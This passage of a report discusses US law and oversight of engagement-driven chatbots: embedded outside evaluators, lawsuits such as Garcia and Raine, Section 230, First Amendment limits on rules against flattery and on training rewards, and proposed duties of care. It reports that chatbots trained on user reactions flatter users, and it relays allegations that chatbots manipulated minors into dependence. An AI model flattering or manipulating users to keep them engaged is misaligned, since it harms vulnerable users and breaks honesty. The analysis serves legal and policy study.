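The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from these orders, and its earlier study of feeds suggests that they could take years. It sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A chatbot company could replace its reward model many times in that period, so the chatbot study may be more useful for writing future rules than for correcting a particular product.

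### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have recently let outside evaluators work much closer to their models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

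In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask a group to delay publication.

Evaluators with this kind of access could avoid several of the problems with DSA audits. They can watch a decision while the company is making it, follow up a suspicious result the same week, and ask the engineers why they chose a particular reward. If the access includes training data and model internals, it resembles what the three successful teams had in Anthropic's experiment. Unlike accounting firms, the evaluators also specialize in AI systems.

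The evaluators have less power than bank examiners, however. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose them, limit their scope or end the arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to be evaluated voluntarily, and they and the evaluators will decide whether to study the reward for flattery. The makers of dedicated companion apps have announced nothing comparable.

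## Lawsuits, duties of care and free speech in the United States

An evaluator invited into a company sees only what the company agrees to show. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the company to hand over training records and internal messages, and lawyers can question its engineers under oath. American courts will also decide which of the new chatbot laws survive, because companies can challenge them as violations of free speech.

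### How plaintiffs sued over feeds

For years, many suits against social media companies failed early because of Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs responded by suing over design, arguing that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized ranking can make a product defective regardless of what the posts contain.

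In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that had harmed a child's mental health, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). The plaintiff, by then a young woman, won $6 million. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused, and both companies appealed in July.

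Meta's argument has some force, because infinite scroll would not have kept her on Instagram if the posts had bored her. But a slot machine's payout schedule is a design choice, even though players come for the money. The appeal may settle how far that reasoning applies to feeds.

On 10 April 2026, Massachusetts' highest court unanimously allowed the state's suit against Meta to proceed, in the first ruling by a state high court on whether Section 230 bars such claims (CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts court rules* (2026)). The court reasoned that Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish but not about how to present it. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the ruling for leaving little of the law's protection intact.

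In August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed an early appeal by Meta. It held that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). About 2,400 suits could therefore continue, although the court did not decide whether Section 230 would defeat them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

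Later that month, during a trial brought by four states, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion. About $5 billion of this depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to limit teenagers' daily and nighttime use, offer them a chronological feed and hide their like counts by default, but it will keep infinite scroll.

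An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal communications, which is more than most DSA auditors used. But it will check compliance with the settlement, not whether the feed's objective is good for teenagers. The auditor's recommendations are not binding, and the public will probably never see its reports.

Lawsuits have revealed more about the objectives of feeds than the audits did. TikTok documents from Kentucky's suit showed that the company planned to judge its 60-minute limit partly by whether media coverage improved public trust, not by whether teenagers spent less time on the app. According to news reports, jurors in Los Angeles saw internal Meta documents about the company's goals for how much time people spent on its services.

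### The chatbot cases

The first prominent chatbot case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in 2024 after months of romantic conversations with a Character.AI character. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, alleging that they had released a defective product and failed to warn families about it.

In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the alleged defects were in its design, such as weak age checks, but not where they were in the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026, the families and companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases without publishing the terms. This case therefore ended before a jury could decide whether the design had caused the death or a trial could make the company's records public.

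In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Adam Raine's parents allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and point to ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner and constant validation. They later alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide to increase engagement. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam misused the product and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help.

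Many more suits followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 in two days of October 2026.

| Case | Filed | Main claims | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Defective design, negligence, wrongful death | Settlement announced January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death | No reported verdict or settlement |
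| Florida's suit against OpenAI | June 2026 | Harm to users, especially minors | State has asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors |
| Eight other states' suits against OpenAI | October 2026 | False claims of safety, misuse of children's data | Early stages, in eight state courts |
| Four suits by individuals or their families against OpenAI | October 2026 | Mainly defective design and negligence | Expected to join coordinated cases in San Francisco |
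| Class action for minors against OpenAI | October 2026 | Collection of children's data | Early stages, in federal court |

Several of these suits concern engagement directly. The eight states cite sycophancy and simulated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them talking and make them dependent. One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family's complaint alleges that the platform "is designed to maximize engagement", according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family.

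These are allegations, and little evidence about ChatGPT's reward has come out in court so far. The best public evidence is OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, but Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, 13 days before that update, so his parents would need records of how the company trained earlier versions.

Internal Meta messages from a New Mexico case, which Reuters reported on in January 2026, came closer to revealing how a company makes such decisions. In them, safety staff objected to AI characters that could hold romantic conversations with minors. But the messages concerned what Meta allowed its chatbots to say, not what it rewarded in training.

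The eight state suits mainly allege deception, so the states may not have to prove that a reward caused a particular injury. The states say OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. Public promises about training could become evidence in such a case. If OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for "non-beneficial time-on-site", a state can ask for its launch metrics and compare them with that statement. This makes voluntary disclosure more meaningful, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

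The social media cases appear to be a model for these suits. Zweifel-Keegan makes this point about the eight states in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's complaint to guide other plaintiffs and to suggest to legislators which features to prohibit.

### Proving that a reward caused harm

A plaintiff who blames the reward usually has to show that it more likely than not made a difference. The example of the flawed business plan illustrates how much depends on details that only the company has. There, the chatbot flattered the user 18% of the time without thumbs up in the reward and 82% with a weight of 2. If training only ever turned candid replies into flattering ones, the chance that it was responsible for a particular flattering reply is:

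(82 − 18) / 82 ≈ 78%

With a weight of 0.5, the chatbot flattered the user 32% of the time, and the same calculation gives 44%. A court that required more than 50% would accept the link in the first case but reject it in this one, even though the company used the same signal in both. Some courts have used similar reasoning in cases about toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk of disease.

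The plaintiff would then have to show that the flattering reply caused an injury. That is harder, especially after a suicide, which may have many causes. A chat log records what the chatbot wrote and how the person responded, but not what would have happened if the chatbot had been candid.

### Section 230 and text the system writes

Section 230 protects a service from being treated as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A company whose chatbot composes a new reply seems to fit that definition, so the reply is probably not someone else's content. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it first tried to have the Garcia case dismissed.

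A company could answer that the model learned from other people's writing and that the user's prompt shaped the reply. This argument is weak when a chatbot generates a message telling a teenager not to confide in a parent, because nobody else wrote it. It is stronger when ChatGPT quotes a web page accurately, or when someone objects to a character description that another Character.AI user wrote. Many chatbot products mix these kinds of text, so courts may have to decide claim by claim.

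A company's First Amendment defense can also weaken its Section 230 defense. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and therefore outside Section 230. The court drew on the Supreme Court's view that the First Amendment can protect how platforms arrange posts, as Mass Law Blog explains. A chatbot company that calls its replies protected speech would find it harder to argue that they came from someone else.

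### What the courts left open about feeds

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. It expressly left open whether feeds that respond only to what users do are also expressive. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit mostly refused to block California's SB 976, which restricts personalized feeds for minors. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on the facts about that feed, so NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, could not challenge the feed restrictions on behalf of all its members. It did block the requirement to hide like counts by default, because that rule singled out particular content. Neither court decided whether ranking by predicted engagement alone is protected speech.

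A settlement can secure a change that a state could not impose by statute. California could not force platforms to hide like counts from minors, but Meta agreed, in settling the states' claims, to hide them for teenagers.

### Flattery, rewards and the First Amendment

A ban on flattery restricts what a chatbot may write. Suppose a state instead barred developers from using hearts or return visits as rewards when they train chatbots offered to minors. The case for preferring this rule runs as follows:

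1. The First Amendment protects what chatbots write.
2. Courts usually strike down laws that restrict protected speech because of its content.
3. A ban on flattery restricts replies because of their content.
4. A ban on certain rewards applies whatever the chatbot writes.
5. A developer expresses no message of its own by letting users' reactions drive training.
6. A rule about the reward is therefore easier to defend than a ban on flattery.

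The judge in the Garcia case was not prepared, at that stage, to accept the first premise. One reason to doubt it is that nobody at the company chose the words of any particular reply. But developers train their models to follow their own written guidelines, which resemble the content standards in *Moody*. Users also have a right to receive information, and the judge let Character.AI invoke its users' rights. If the premise is false, states could easily defend both rules and would have less reason to choose between them.

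The second premise describes strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and to restrict no more speech than necessary. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies showed only correlations. New York would have similar trouble defending a restriction on flattery, since none of the main experiments tested minors.

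Some courts have since become more receptive to laws that protect children online. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography under a more lenient standard, though the case concerned material that minors have no right to see. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. Techdirt argues that the judges relied on alarming anecdotes and ignored evidence that the effects on children are mixed.

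The third premise seems right, since an investigator can't identify flattery without judging what the reply says. New York's clause may also favor one viewpoint, because a chatbot could tell a teenager that a poem is terrible but not that it is wonderful. New York could answer that it is regulating a manipulative product, as consumer law does when it prohibits false advertising. That argument works for a companion that invents a reason why the user must buy it a gift, but less well for an opinion about a poem, which is neither an advertisement nor clearly false. California's clause should be easier to defend, because it covers only excessive praise and requires reasonable measures.

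The main objection to the fourth premise comes from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). The Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing drugs. Vermont said the law regulated data, but the Court found that it burdened speech. A developer could likewise argue that legislators ban hearts as a reward only because they dislike what the resulting chatbot writes.

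Vermont, however, had singled out drug marketers while letting others use the same records. A ban on particular rewards would apply to every developer. It would restrict a training method rather than what a chatbot may say, since a company that wanted a cheerful chatbot could still ask for one in its guidelines.

Even so, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The state would have to show that the problem is real and that the law doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. Williams and colleagues' simulations would help the state. Meta's experiment with Love reactions would help both sides, because the chatbot became less helpful but also asked fewer follow-up questions. A ban on all user feedback would be hard to defend, because developers also use feedback to find errors.

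The fifth premise depends on the question *Moody* left open. A chatbot trained only on hearts would closely resemble a feed that responds only to behavior. Real developers mix signals, and choosing a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts could count as an editorial judgment about how a chatbot should sound. But if the company chose the weight to improve retention, the idea it was expressing would be harder to identify. A developer that trains mainly on written principles, which Anthropic uses in part, would have a stronger free-speech claim than one that trains mainly on reactions.

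The conclusion is therefore plausible as a comparison, but it does not show that a rule about rewards would survive. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a ban on flattery, and it would not cover engagement signals from paid annotators unless legislators included them.

### Challenges to state laws

Nobody appears to have sued over the New York or California chatbot laws yet. On 13 November 2026, however, NetChoice sued over a New York law that would make social media platforms display mental health warnings written by the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It has brought a similar case in California, and a court has already blocked a comparable measure in Colorado (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

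These cases matter for chatbot disclosures because the First Amendment also limits what a state can force companies to say. Courts are more likely to uphold a required statement if it is factual and uncontroversial. "You are talking to an AI" should qualify, and so should a statement of whether the operator trains on users' ratings. A warning that AI companions damage mental health would be easier to challenge because the evidence is disputed.

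In the closest recent challenge to an AI law, xAI argued in July 2026 that Minnesota's ban on software that creates fake nude images restricts speech because of its content. A judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed. The ruling does little to settle whether a chatbot's replies are speech. But a judge could likewise refuse to block New York's S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January, if a company waits until the last days of December to challenge it.

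### Federal moves to override state law

Congress could make these disputes irrelevant by overriding state law, which lawyers call preemption. President Trump has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. His December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for federal legislation that would override these laws but spare otherwise lawful child safety rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

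In 2026, two House members from different parties published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A state ban on flattery might survive such a law because it regulates what a finished chatbot tells users. A rule about training rewards seems easier to defend under the First Amendment, but it would be more exposed to preemption because training is part of development, unless Congress added an exception for child safety.

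### Duties of care and loyalty

A legislature could also impose a general duty and let regulators and courts work out what it requires. A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. A duty of loyalty would go further and forbid companies to put their own interests ahead of their users', just as lawyers must not put their own interests ahead of their clients'. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued for years that online companies owe similar duties because people depend on them and can't see how they use personal data.

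In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) propose a duty for companion companies that combines both ideas. They find that existing rules mostly target particular content, design features or procedures, whereas the underlying problem is the power a company gains when people depend emotionally on its product. A list of prohibited messages may also miss harm that builds gradually.

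Lists also go out of date quickly. S9051B names twelve features, and an operator can invent one that is not on the list. Under a general duty, the operator would still have to explain why the new feature was reasonable.

The difference between a duty of care and a duty of loyalty matters when a company releases whichever version of a chatbot has the best retention, a practice that no American chatbot clause restricts. A court applying a duty of care would ask whether a reasonable developer would have tested that version for sycophancy before releasing it. Now that OpenAI has published its account of the GPT-4o update, a developer could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. A duty of loyalty raises the harder question of whether the company may prefer a version that brings people back over one that gives them better advice.

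American negligence law already imposes a general duty on companies to take reasonable care, and the plaintiffs in the chatbot cases rely on it. But a negligence suit can normally be brought only after someone has been hurt, and bereaved families must find the money and strength to pursue it. A statutory duty could let an attorney general act earlier and demand the company's records without having to prove what caused a particular death.

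Companies would not know what a duty of care required until courts had applied it, and by then they might have replaced the model several times. Cautious companies could respond by preventing their models from discussing suicide or sexuality at all, as ITIF fears. A duty to protect users' mental health could also face a First Amendment challenge if companies could satisfy it only by suppressing lawful speech. A duty that covered how companies train and test their models would be less vulnerable to this challenge.

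In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a different objection to Balkin's proposal, arguing that a company cannot be loyal to its users if its income depends on keeping them engaged, because its directors also owe duties to shareholders. This objection is most serious for companions funded by advertising, though subscriptions don't remove it entirely.

Fraser and colleagues recognize that companies will press legislators to say exactly what the duty requires. They say such pressure turned the United Kingdom's planned duty of care for online platforms into a set of fairly specific rules that protect companies from liability if they follow them. The states' case against Meta narrowed in a similar way, from broad claims about harmful design to a settlement that lists features.

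They would keep specific rules for known dangers and have regulators and companies regularly update guidance on the rest. Following the guidance would count in a company's favor but would not prove that it had met its duty. Companies will object that they could then follow every instruction and still be punished. One answer would be to exempt companies that followed the guidance from penalties but still let courts order them to change how they train or select their models.
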